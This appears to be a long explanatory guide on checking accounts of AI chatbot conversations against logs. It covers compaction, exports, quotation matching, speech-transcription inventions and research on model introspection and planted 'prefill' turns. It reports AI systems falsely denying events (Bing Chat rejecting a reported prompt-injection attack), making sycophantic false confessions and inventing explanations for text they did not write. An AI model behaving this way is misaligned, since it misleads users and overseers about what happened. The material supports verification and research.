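After compaction, a model may have to describe a conversation from a short note. For the exchange about the flat, the note might read, "User wants to redecorate a rented flat. Told him to check the lease, deposit at risk. He chose a rug." If someone then asks for a word-for-word transcript, the model can't provide one, however strict the instruction, and should say so. If it writes one anyway, it will invent all the dialogue, and the note doesn't mention that he first chose blue paint.

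A long session may go through compaction several times. Each new summary covers the previous summary and the newer messages, so the model summarises the opening of the conversation again each time. If one summary omits a doubt, later ones can't restore it. A summary may also drop the wording that marked a guess as a guess. Tekofsky worried about this kind of loss in the case of o3's placeholder account in the AI Village.

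A summary is particularly likely to go wrong when the user has changed their mind, because it has to report the current choice and the log contains both the old and the new one. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, in which a user gives a value, such as a date, and later replaces it. Probes trained on the models' internal activity could still identify the old value at the point where the user had first mentioned it. They were correct in 87 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

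The old value also continued to affect the models' behaviour. Dokme and Heck replayed errors in which a model had searched a database using a value the user had replaced. When they stopped the model from reading the old mention, Qwen-7B corrected 17 of 28 errors (61 per cent) and Llama-8B corrected 47 of 121 (39 per cent). Hiding random or unrelated text corrected only 7 to 11 per cent. In a separate test, larger models were better at choosing the current value, so the problem may be smaller in the products most people use.

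These models were writing database queries, but writing a summary requires the same choice. A summary that reads "User will paint the bedroom blue" would be wrong about the outcome, yet someone searching the log would find that the user had said something very similar.

An accurate summary, however, can be better for the model than the full conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn dialogues in which a user reports changes to a budget or a warehouse's stock, for example, and asks a question each time. In one condition, the model received the whole dialogue, including its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In the other, it received only the latest message and a summary of the state before that message. If the question was about crates in warehouse B, the summary would give the number there before the latest delivery.

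| Model | Full dialogue, turns 1–5 | Full dialogue, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 8% | 71% |

Over the whole dialogue, the summary raised accuracy, the share of correct answers, by 52 to 59 percentage points, so summaries don't always make things worse. GPT-4o-mini's sampled answers to the same question also became more similar in wording as its accuracy fell, so consistency late in a long chat is weak evidence that an answer is right.

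In this experiment, unlike in compaction, a separate program calculated the summary from the events, so it was always correct. Şenol expects summaries written by the model itself to do less well, but didn't test them. The summary also shortened the input and removed the model's earlier mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from having the right numbers.

In a smaller experiment, Şenol isolated the effect of keeping the model's replies. Models attempted 48 maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece, once with their own earlier replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90 to 69 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 35 to 6 per cent. A third model, Llama-4 Scout, also did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. The hardest questions in the long-dialogue test were too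 easy for a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, so the sharp decline in that test may not occur in the best current models.

The state summary works because it discards whatever no longer applies. That helps a model calculate the current stock, but it removes details needed to recount the conversation, such as who reported a delivery, which answer was wrong and when the user corrected it. Şenol recommends storing a task's state separately from the transcript, which would let the software keep the transcript while sending the model only a short summary. If the software keeps only the summary, a model can report the number of crates correctly and still have to invent the conversation that led to it.

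## How to check an account of a conversation against the log

Checking a quotation requires the original record, which is easiest to get on the day of the conversation, and it is best to save the log before anyone starts drafting. If you ask the model for a draft in the same chat, the draft becomes part of the log, and in a long session the software may replace the turns you want to quote with a summary. People also delete chats, and an app may hide an old reply when the user asks for a new one.

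### Saving and describing the log

The best record comes from an API, the interface through which programs use a model. A program can save each request and raw reply, with the role labels, settings and tool calls. Most people have only an app, which gives a less complete record.

| Record | What it preserves | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| API requests and replies | Everything the program sent and received | Text that the provider adds on its own servers |
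| Account export | The chats still in the account | Deleted chats, the system prompt and perhaps old versions of a turn |
| Share link | The chat, or one reply, as it stood when someone made the link | Later messages, and the rest of the chat if the link covers one reply |
| Screenshot | The wording and order on the screen | Anything off the screen, collapsed tool output and old versions of a turn |
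| Screen recording | Typing, edits and timing as well as wording | The system prompt, memory notes and tool calls that the app doesn't display |

It's best to request an export early. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, it can take up to seven days to arrive, and if you request it in the settings, the download link expires after 24 hours. The export contains the conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can search, along with a viewer. It can't restore deleted chats. Members of a Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspace can't export their own data and have to ask the workspace owner.

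OpenAI's page doesn't specify whether the export keeps the old version of an edited message or a regenerated reply. You can test this by editing a message and regenerating a reply in a trial chat, then searching the export for the old wording. This matters because someone could generate a reply five times and publish only the strangest one. The quote would be accurate, but an export without old versions wouldn't show the other four replies, whereas a screen recording would.

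A shared chat can change or become unavailable, so an editor who receives a link should save the page the same day. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account is a snapshot, which the owner can update. A link from a company workspace can include messages added after it was shared, and only members of that workspace can open it. If the owner deletes the chat or the account, the link stops working. The editor can also continue the shared chat, which creates a private copy in the editor's account that survives if the owner deletes the link. The editor should then note where the original ends, so that nobody mistakes the new messages for part of it.

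It is best to copy the memory notes and custom instructions on the day of the conversation. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI includes custom instructions in the export, but changes to them affect only later chats, so the current instructions may not be the ones the model received.

A short note saved with the log should give the model's full version name, the app or harness, the date, time and time zone, and the settings, including whether memory and web search were on. "Claude" or "ChatGPT" isn't specific enough, because each name covers many models.

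The next step is to calculate a hash of each file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If you calculate the hash again a year later and it matches, the file hasn't changed.

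The hash doesn't prove that the file was genuine to begin with. If the author deleted a turn before calculating it, or a model made up the whole transcript, the hash will still match. It also doesn't prove the date, because anyone can calculate a hash today and claim to have done it in March. If you email the hash to an editor on the day you calculate it, the editor can confirm that it existed by then. Opening the log in a word processor and saving it again can change the hash even if every word stays the same, so it is safer to work on a copy.

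### Numbering the turns

Suppose a journalist is writing about a man who asked a chatbot why his boiler kept cutting out. The log, invented for this example, has 16 turns. In turn 2 the model suggests pressing the reset button. In turn 7 the man mentions that his carbon monoxide alarm chirped last night, and in turn 8 the model tells him to leave the boiler off until an engineer has visited.

Number every message in the log, including tool messages, and put a turn number beside each statement in the draft that depends on the log. Four of those statements might look like this:

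| Statement in the draft | Type | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| The boiler had been off since Tuesday | Paraphrase | 5 |
| "You should switch the boiler back on before an engineer has checked the flue and the carbon monoxide alarm." | Quotation | 8 |
| The model warned him before he had mentioned the alarm | Order | 7 and 8, but in the opposite order |
| The model found him a local engineer | Action | None, because the log has no tool messages |

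The first statement is accurate and the other three are wrong, but a search for quotations would catch only the misquotation. The mistake about the order flatters the model most, because it presents a sensible response to new information as an unprompted insight.

Turn numbers also keep the program from matching a quotation to the wrong passage. A short quotation such as "yes, do that" may occur several times in a long log, from either speaker, so the program should look in the turn the draft cites and check who wrote that turn.

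### Matching the quotations

A program can check the wording in three passes. The first looks for an exact character-by-character match. If the writer has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, the program should look for each part separately and check that the parts appear in the same order in the log.

The second pass normalises both texts by removing differences that usually don't matter. It replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones and treats any run of spaces or line breaks as one space. If there is still no match, it can ignore capitalisation and then punctuation. The program should record which step produced the match, because punctuation can change the meaning. For example, the question "so its safe?" and the claim "So it's safe." become identical when the program ignores capitalisation and punctuation.

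The third pass calculates the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Suppose the passage in the log has m words and the quotation has n. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the passage and the first j words of the quotation. Then

d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j

d(i, j) = min[d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1, d(i − 1, j − 1) + c]

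Here c is 0 if word i of the passage is the same as word j of the quotation, and 1 if it isn't. The three options in the brackets correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The program fills in a table of these values from the shortest openings to the full texts, then converts the final distance into a score:

similarity = 1 − d(m, n) / max(m, n)

If the quotation comes from the middle of a long turn, the program compares it with each passage of similar length in that turn and keeps the best score.

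The draft about the boiler quotes 12 turns, with these results:

| Quotation | Best match in the log | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | The same characters | Exact match | Check the speaker and the context |
| 10 | Turn 5, with a straight apostrophe and a double space | Match after normalising | Accept |
| 11 | Turn 8, with "should not" instead of "should" | 95% similar | Restore "not" |
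| 12 | None | No source | Ask the author |

Quotation 11 is the dangerous one. In the log, the model wrote, "You should not switch the boiler back on before an engineer has checked the flue and the carbon monoxide alarm." The draft drops "not", which turns the warning into advice to switch the boiler back on before the check. The original sentence has 20 words, so an edit distance of 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 1/20, or 95 per cent. Measured in characters, the similarity is about 96 per cent, because the draft lacks only four of 111.

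Suppose another user typed "dont no if its safe" and the draft corrected this to "don't know if it's safe". After normalising, one word in five is different, so the similarity is 80 per cent. A program that accepted everything above 90 per cent would accept the reversed warning and reject the corrected spelling. No threshold can separate harmless changes from harmful ones, so the score is useful mainly for finding the right passage, and a person has to read every near match beside the original.

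In quotation 12, the man ends the chat with "You may have saved our lives," but his last message in the log is "ok thanks will ring them". The checker should ask the author where the line came from before cutting it. The man might have said it to the journalist by phone, in which case the quotation is real and the article has put it in the wrong conversation. It might also be in an earlier version of a message he edited, if the export leaves out earlier versions. If the author can't find a source, the line has to be cut.

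A quotation can have a source in the log and still mislead readers. Eleven of the 12 quotations have a source, but one of the 11 reverses the model's advice. Even an exact match can mislead if it leaves out part of the sentence. Suppose quotation 4 is "It is probably safe", and the full sentence in turn 14 is "It is probably safe to leave the heating off for one night." Someone who reads only the quotation will think the boiler is safe.

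### Reading in both directions

The checks so far start from statements in the draft and compare them with the log, so they can reveal what the draft has added or changed, but not anything important it leaves out. To find omissions, someone has to go through the log turn by turn, mark each turn as quoted, paraphrased or omitted, and consider whether each omitted turn would change how a reader understands anything in the draft.

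In the boiler example, this would lead to turn 2, where the model suggested pressing the reset button. The article leaves this out and presents the model as careful from the start, and the journalist could correct all 12 quotations without fixing that. The man hadn't yet told the model about the alarm, but a reader deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a faulty boiler would want to know that it first advised a restart and gave the warning only after he happened to mention the chirping.

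Preferably, someone other than the author should check the article against the log, because the author already knows what the article is supposed to show and can easily dismiss an awkward turn as irrelevant. If the log is impractical to read in full, as 1,000 turns would be for a short article, the checker can read several turns on either side of every quotation, then search the rest for places where the user objects or the model corrects itself. Someone who has read only part of a log shouldn't write that something never happened in it.

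### Voice conversations

Unlike the log of a typed chat, the log of a voice chat may not contain the words the model received. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Realtime API, which developers use to build voice assistants, the main model takes in the audio directly while a separate speech recognition model writes the transcript. The main model may reply before the transcript is ready. The transcript can also differ from the main model's interpretation of the audio, and OpenAI advises developers to treat it as "a rough guide".

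OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" and the model correctly replies about an auto accident. In the forum thread *Gemini Live API*, a developer reports an error that is harder to spot. He told Google's voice model, "My wifi doesn't work," and the model answered that, but the transcript read "My wife isn't well." This is only one user's report, but it shows how a quotation can match the log exactly and still misquote the user. The faulty transcript would also make the model's reply look callous.

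So the user's side of a voice transcript is an account of the audio. With dictation, by contrast, ChatGPT turns the recording into text that the user can edit before sending, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*. The model receives that text, mistakes included, so the text is the log. Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* reports that voice conversations now take place inside the ordinary chat with a live transcript. Typed and spoken turns can therefore appear in the same thread, so it helps to mark the spoken ones when numbering the turns.

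Speech recognition software can also produce whole sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. The speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, who tend to pause for longer. About 1.4 per cent of the transcriptions contained invented text. Of these, 38 per cent included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition.

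Koenecke and colleagues looked for invented text by transcribing the same audio twice, since real speech should come out much the same both times. Their candidates were passages that differed between the runs and were longer than the human transcript. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but both transcripts added cooking instructions, one for softening butter in a mixing bowl and the other for dipping sticks in egg wash.

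This test is easy for anyone who still has the audio, but it misses inventions that are the same in both runs, which may be common. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to thousands of clips from company earnings calls and mark the words that seven speech models had invented. On average, each model's ten most frequent phrases made up 55 per cent of its inventions. They included "thank you", "okay" and "yes", and an agent could mistake an invented "yes" for the user's approval.

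All seven models invented text, in 21 to 44 per cent of the clips. But Barański and colleagues had deliberately chosen clips on which the models disagreed, so those figures don't apply to ordinary calls. Other results from 2026 vary even more:

- Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper's large-v3 model wrote words for 61.9 per cent of 42 clips containing only room noise.
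- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which despite its title is about whispered speech, reports that three newer systems wrote text for 25 to 29 per cent of recordings in which the correct output was nothing.
- In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two speech models had rates of up to 20 per cent on a noisy set of recordings and low rates on a cleaner one.
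- *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) gives rates between 0.014 and 0.4 per cent for four recent models on standard benchmarks.

The kind of audio explains much of this range. Zolkepli searched existing collections of recordings for obvious failures, such as words where a detector found no speech, and found them in 2.94 per cent of clips from meetings but only 0.41 per cent of clips from podcasts and YouTube. The podcast clips had been cut to the speech, without the silences where Whisper is most likely to invent something. A voice chat with long pauses is therefore riskier than a good benchmark score suggests.

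Machine transcripts also need checking for both invented and missing words, because a system that invents less may miss more. One version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7 per cent of Zolkepli's silent clips. But it recovered 41.1 per cent of the phrases that were in the audio, compared with 69.8 per cent for the model it was based on.

Transcripts of speech may also have been tidied already. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six services using transcripts from October 2023. Most of them removed fillers such as "um" by default, and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words, so a hesitant "yes, um, yes I suppose" may look firmer in the transcript. Six people with aphasia who gave their preferences all wanted the cleanest version, which they felt best reflected what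 they had meant to say. A journalist might reasonably follow that preference, but a researcher studying hesitation couldn't. Whisper was the only one of the six services that invented text, in at least 0.9 per cent of files, though the systems tested are now three years old.

A low error rate for the whole transcript isn't enough reassurance. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

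S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text. This is the edit distance with a different denominator, and it has the same weakness. Barański and colleagues found inventions in transcripts with an error rate of just 6.25 per cent.

You also can't safely leave the checking to another language model. Barański and colleagues gave two models both the transcript and a corrected reference text. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 64 per cent of the inventions, and about 70 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o mini flagged were false alarms. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. For now, a person should listen to every passage the article quotes, including any pause before or after it.

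That requires the audio, and OpenAI's information on how long it keeps audio is inconsistent. It keeps dictation audio for as long as the chat stays in the history, but automatically deletes recordings from ChatGPT's record mode after transcription. For voice chats, OpenAI states on an undated training page that it keeps the audio as long as the chat, while Sonix's *How to Save and Transcribe Your ChatGPT Voice Conversations* gives a limit of 30 days. Sonix sells transcription, so its page is weaker evidence. Making your own recording, where the law allows it, is safest.

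Developers can also send the user's audio back to the model that answered it and ask for a word-for-word transcript. OpenAI estimates that this costs three to five times as much as the built-in transcript if the model gets only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it gets the whole session. The result is better evidence of how the model interpreted the audio than of what the user said, because a model that misinterpreted "wifi" the first time will probably do so again.

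### Replaying the prompts

If you can't get the log, you can send the same prompts to the same model and compare the replies. Senator Bernie Sanders's interview with Claude about AI and privacy, published as a nine-minute video in March 2026, shows how much this can establish. Sanders asked about a moratorium on new data centres, and Claude gave arguments on both sides. When he objected that AI companies were spending heavily to block regulation, Claude told him he was right and that it had been "naive about the political reality".

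Some viewers wondered whether Sanders's staff had given Claude instructions before filming. Techdirt (2026) argued that the interview couldn't reveal much about the industry because a chatbot's answers follow the framing of the questions.

A Claude user and his assistant, which also runs on Claude, then repeated the conversation through the API and published the results. They first sent Sanders's questions in order, with no system prompt. Claude again changed its position after the objection about lobbying, but described this as changing "the calculus" and never called itself naive. It also pointed out that it couldn't verify the senator's identity, which it hadn't done in the video.

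They recognised a weakness in this test. Claude's earlier answers differed from those in the video, so by the time the objection came, Claude was replying to a different conversation. In a second test, they supplied both sides of the video's transcript up to that point and generated only the next reply. They did this three times each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. All six replies moved towards a moratorium, and none used the word "naive".

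The write-up concluded that the change of position was real but the dramatic wording wasn't. The first part is fair as a statement about what Claude tends to do, but the second goes too far. If Claude used "naive" in one reply out of five, the chance of six replies without it would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so the result is compatible with Claude having used the word on the day. The conditions may also have been different. Sanders's session could have used another version of Claude, the app's system prompt, custom instructions or saved memories, and the replay relied on a transcript of a video that someone may have edited.

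Finding "naive" in all six replies wouldn't have authenticated the video either. It would have shown that the line was typical of Claude, but a competent forger would also write a typical line. The assistant also drafted the write-up, so the write-up is a model's account of conversations with a model. The people who ran the experiment published the replies and the script, and anyone citing it should check those first.

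Replays are more useful for a claim about the model's general behaviour. To test an article's claim that "Claude agrees with whoever pushes back", a checker can run a few dozen replays with a few versions of the objection, including some bad arguments. The checker should use the original model version and settings if they are still available, give the model the exact history, and report every reply, including the dull ones.

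### A short checklist

1. Save the log, the memory notes and any audio before drafting.
2. Record the model version, app, settings, date and time, and send a hash of each file to someone else.
3. Number the turns, including tool messages, and mark the spoken ones.
4. Give a turn number for every quotation, paraphrase, action and claim about order.
5. Run the exact, normalised and near matches, then read every near match yourself.
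6. Find the source of every unmatched quotation or cut it.
7. Read the log from beginning to end for omissions that change the meaning.
8. Listen to the audio behind every spoken quotation.

### When there is no log

Sometimes the log is gone. In the forum post *Love voice chat but why is it so unreliable?*, a user describes a 45-minute brainstorming session with ChatGPT whose transcript vanished when they left voice mode. A copy may still exist elsewhere. Someone who received a share link may have continued the chat in their own account. A user who can't sign in can still request their data through OpenAI's privacy portal. A company may be able to find a stored request from its ID, as Cursor did for the user with the invented "I choose B". If only part of the log survives, you can quote that part and show where it begins and ends.

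If no record of the conversation survives, the article shouldn't quote it directly, but it can report what the person remembers. In the boiler case, the journalist could write, "He remembers the chatbot telling him to leave the boiler off. No record of the chat survives." This is less vivid than a quotation, but it makes clear that the claim rests on memory. The journalist should ask the person to write down what they remember before they see a draft, because reading another account can make people doubt their own memory, as happened to Liu's wife when she read ChatGPT's version of a school meeting.

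A replay, a compaction summary or the model's own reconstruction should not be used to fill in missing words. A model's agreement that the chat took place doesn't corroborate the account, since the model may have no access to the chat. If the story depends on the exact wording of a reply and nobody has a record of it, that part of the story isn't ready to publish.

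## What asking the model about the conversation can and cannot establish

Someone who finds a strange line in a chat usually asks the model about it before looking for a log. The answers are inconsistent. Claude blamed Dwyer for the invented message in his session but sided with the commenter in Young's thread. Asking "Did I say that?" can miss a real problem or turn up one that doesn't exist, and its reliability depends on what the question is about.

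### Text, events and reasons

The question "Does anyone mention travel insurance?" is about the text of the invented trip-budget chat. The model can look for such a message if it is still in the context window, and anyone with the log can check the answer.

The question "Did the user type turn 5?" concerns an event outside the text. To answer it, the model has only the role marker, which the harness may have got wrong. The model also has no direct access to deleted turns or other people's sessions. It may be able to look something up with a tool, as Claude did when it searched Huber's files, but then the evidence is the search result, not the model's answer.

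A user who asks a model "Why did you mention insurance?" is asking about the processing that produced the sentence about insurance. Without some access to that processing, the model can only suggest a reason that fits the text, as any other reader could.

### A word the model never chose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models have such access. Anthropic announced the results in October 2025.

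In the experiment that comes closest to testing whether models can recognize their own words, Lindsey showed them a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word they thought of. Before they could answer, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their reply (a technique called prefilling). Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually called it an accident. This was the better of the two options, but the question didn't offer the correct answer, which was that someone else had written the word.

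A model could reach that answer by rereading the exchange and judging that "bread" was an odd reply, or by drawing on its own internal activity from when it read the sentence. To distinguish between the two, Lindsey changed the internal activity and kept the text the same.

This required a pattern of activity that stood for "bread". Lindsey recorded the numbers inside the network just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for 100 other words:

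pattern(bread) = activity(bread) − average activity(other words)

Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the planted word. This made the model more likely to claim it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why the sentence had brought the word to mind. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.1 gave its reason confidently. In the "bread" example, it began an explanation but backed away from it because it was so strange.

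Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and used patterns for other words as a control. Adding the planted word's pattern after the word itself, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Of the nine released models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

So the answers depended on more than a fresh reading of the text. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either condition, and it claimed the word more often when its earlier activity matched. "I meant to say that" is therefore at best evidence that the text fits what the model was inclined to say. An invented line that fits the conversation well could pass the same check.

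### One success in five

In another experiment, Lindsey asked about the internal activity directly, telling the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network and asking whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, the released models made no false reports.

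In one of the odder failures, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean" and the model denied any injected thought, but the pattern still affected its wording. The model added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The wording of the question mattered too, because a vague question produced false alarms that the explicit one had avoided. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20 per cent of the time without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept.

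In another experiment, models read a sentence while a pattern was injected into their internal activity. They could often name a word related to the pattern and still copy the sentence exactly, so a model may report the text correctly whether or not its report about its own processing is right. In the last experiment, models copied out a sentence under instructions to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word was stronger than when they were told not to think about it. Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection.

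Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The experiments used few prompts, and injected patterns never occur in ordinary use. The tests also predate every Claude model released after Opus 4.1, so the 20 per cent figure may not hold for current models.

Other researchers have since reproduced the detection of injected concepts in openly available models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts and found no false alarms in 80 control trials. However, the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar result from Lederman and Mahowald, in which models could detect that something was unusual but often made up what it was.

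*Latent Introspection* (2026) found traces of detection in a Qwen model even when the injection affected only an earlier turn. It also cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual. If the same is true of ordinary conversations, a model could correctly report that a line looks wrong but invent the explanation.

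Training also affects these answers. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the ability first appears during post-training. *Latent Introspection* reports a study that weakened a model's tendency to refuse by removing the internal patterns behind it. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's answer of "I don't notice anything" may therefore partly reflect how it has learned to talk about itself.

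### Planted turns

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of a doubtful transcript because its experiments changed only the text. The researchers wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model would choose a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then planted text on the assistant's side of the conversation that argued for the option the model had not chosen, and asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier content.

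| Planted text | Share that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised |
|---|---|
| Opening of the reasoning | 34% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned its own untouched text in this test. The two kinds of error can be combined into one score:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own text claimed + share of planted text disowned)

For a complete earlier turn, that gives ½ × (100 + 9), or 54.5 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

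The two possible answers are worth very different amounts. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a turn is planted. If the model disowns it, these rates suggest that it is planted. If the model claims it, the chance that it is planted becomes

(0.5 × 0.91) / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.48

The model's assurance has moved your estimate from 50 per cent to 48.

These rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. The version above explained that someone might have tampered with the transcript. Accuracy was lower in every condition when the model was asked "Was every word in your previous turns actually written by you?", which is closer to what most people would ask. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason first, or described the signs of tampering in detail, its balanced accuracy on complete turns rose to about 70 per cent.

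Style affected recognition even more. Opus 4.5 had written the planted passages on instruction in separate sessions. When another model rephrased them, Opus 4.5 recognised them as planted much more often. When Opus 4.5 wrote them with five of its ordinary replies to imitate, its recognition rates fell to 6 per cent for reasoning and zero for the other two. Some models missed far cruder changes. When Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite their planted text in pirate dialect, DeepSeek V3 accepted practically all 2,076 examples as its own, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 99.7 per cent of its set as planted.

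Unlike the shorter tasks, longer ones did produce false alarms. When shown records of coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done nearly all of it, including most of its own successful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when it claimed a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests. It added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini and GPT-5.2 were both more likely to claim successful work than failures.

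A model can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. Opus 4.5 correctly denied that one transcript was its own because it contained tags that the testing software had added. The model received these tags, but people couldn't see them in the software's viewer. On a set of chat logs, leaving the tags in changed Opus 4.5's rate of attribution by 24 percentage points.

All these tests changed the assistant's side of the conversation, so they don't show how often a model would recognise an invented user message, which is what Dwyer and Nicholls were asking about.

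### False denials

A false denial can concern the text of a chat or an event outside it. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user posted *did chatgpt just gaslight me*, with transcripts of a conversation that began with an innocuous question. ChatGPT appeared to ignore its earlier answers, and it contradicted itself more as the user asked about them. The transcripts were complete, so readers could compare the later answers with the earlier ones.

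Microsoft's Bing Chat became the best-known example a few months later. Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists the main reports from its launch in February 2023 and recalls it "gaslighting and defaming people". On 10 February, Ars Technica reported that a prompt injection attack had made Bing Chat reveal its secrets. Four days later, the site reported that when users showed the chatbot an Ars Technica article, it rejected the account of the attack as false.

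The attack had happened in other people's sessions, so Bing Chat had no record of it. It could have said that it couldn't confirm the report, but it denied that the attack had happened. Some readers might have given that denial extra weight because it came from the system under attack.

Compaction can create the same problem within one conversation by removing the turn in question. Calling a denial a contradiction therefore requires checking that the turn was still in the context window when the user asked.

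### False confessions

A model can also admit to an error that it didn't make. Suppose the user in the budget chat writes, "You told me it came to 860 euros. Why did you get that wrong?" The log shows that the model gave the correct total, 880. The model might still reply, "You're right, I'm sorry. I made a mistake when I added up the items." The user presents the error as fact, and an apology is a common reply to a complaint. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. If the user presses harder, the model may add a cause, such as having left out part of the food budget, which makes the confession more convincing but adds no evidence.

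The planted turns in Wang and colleagues' study led to similar confessions without any accusation. In one case, the planted turn expressed a preference for a manicured lawn. When the user then asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 switched to the wildflower garden and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued," although it had not written that answer. When the researchers then asked about tampering, it still claimed to have written the planted turn.

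They also planted a turn arguing that waking a niece for school was immoral. Opus 4.5 reversed that verdict and attributed it to "overthinking". In 493 replies where it resisted planted text on ethics and AI safety, the model almost never suggested that someone else had written the text. It blamed the question or described the text as its own mistake.

A model's apology or explanation isn't evidence of a cause, because models fluently explain both text they wrote and text that an experimenter wrote for them. In Lindsey's experiment, the model made up its reasons for "bread" even though its claim depended partly on real internal activity. An answer can therefore be partly based on the model's processing and partly invented, and its confident wording doesn't show the reader which part is which.

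A model's explanation of its error can still give you something to test. If the explanation is that an instruction in the system prompt caused the error, for example, you can replay the conversation without that instruction.

### How to question a model about a log

The model is most useful for finding passages that an ordinary search would miss. In the boiler chat, a journalist who searches for "restart" won't find turn 2, where the model suggested pressing the reset button. A model given the log may match the two by meaning.

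A fresh session with memory switched off is better for questioning the model than the original chat, where it also reads its earlier denials and apologies and will tend to agree with them in its next answer. The new session should receive a numbered copy of the log, without the draft article or your suspicions. The copy should keep the role labels but leave out technical metadata, since the hidden tags affected Opus 4.5's answers. If the log is too long for one session, you can divide it and record which turns each session received.

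It helps to ask a question whose answer you can check, and to make it easy for the model to report that it found nothing: "Does either speaker suggest restarting the boiler? Give the turn number, the speaker's label and the exact words, or answer 'not found'." This is better than "Why did you tell him to restart it?", which assumes that someone suggested a restart and that it was the model.

Finally, search the log for the words the model returns, using the matching procedure for quotations.

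| Model's answer | Search of the log | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a turn and a quotation | The words are in that turn | The passage exists, under the label shown in the log |
| Gives a turn and a quotation | The words aren't there | The model altered or invented the quotation, so read the turn |
| "Not found" | The passage turns up | The denial is false |
| "Not found" | Nothing turns up | Those words are absent, but a paraphrase may exist, so read the log |

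Two further checks take a few minutes. You can ask the same model about several lines that you know are in the log and several that you made up. If it identifies made-up lines as real, you have reason to be more cautious about its other answers. You can also ask the question twice, in separate sessions, once implying that the user asked about the reset button and once implying that he didn't. If the model's answers match the implication both times, they depend on the question's wording rather than on the log.

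In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking a neutral question detected less planted text than asking one that described tampering. But in conversations with a complete, unaltered earlier turn, opening with a warning about tampering raised the rate at which Opus 4.5 departed from its own previous answer from 1 to 12 per cent. If you suspect tampering, comparing the transcript with the stored requests is a better check than rewording the question.

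A fresh session can't explain why the original model wrote a line, because it has only the text and not any internal activity from the original run that might have informed an answer. It also can't establish who typed a message, which requires asking the person at the keyboard and checking the software's records.

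## How to measure these errors in research

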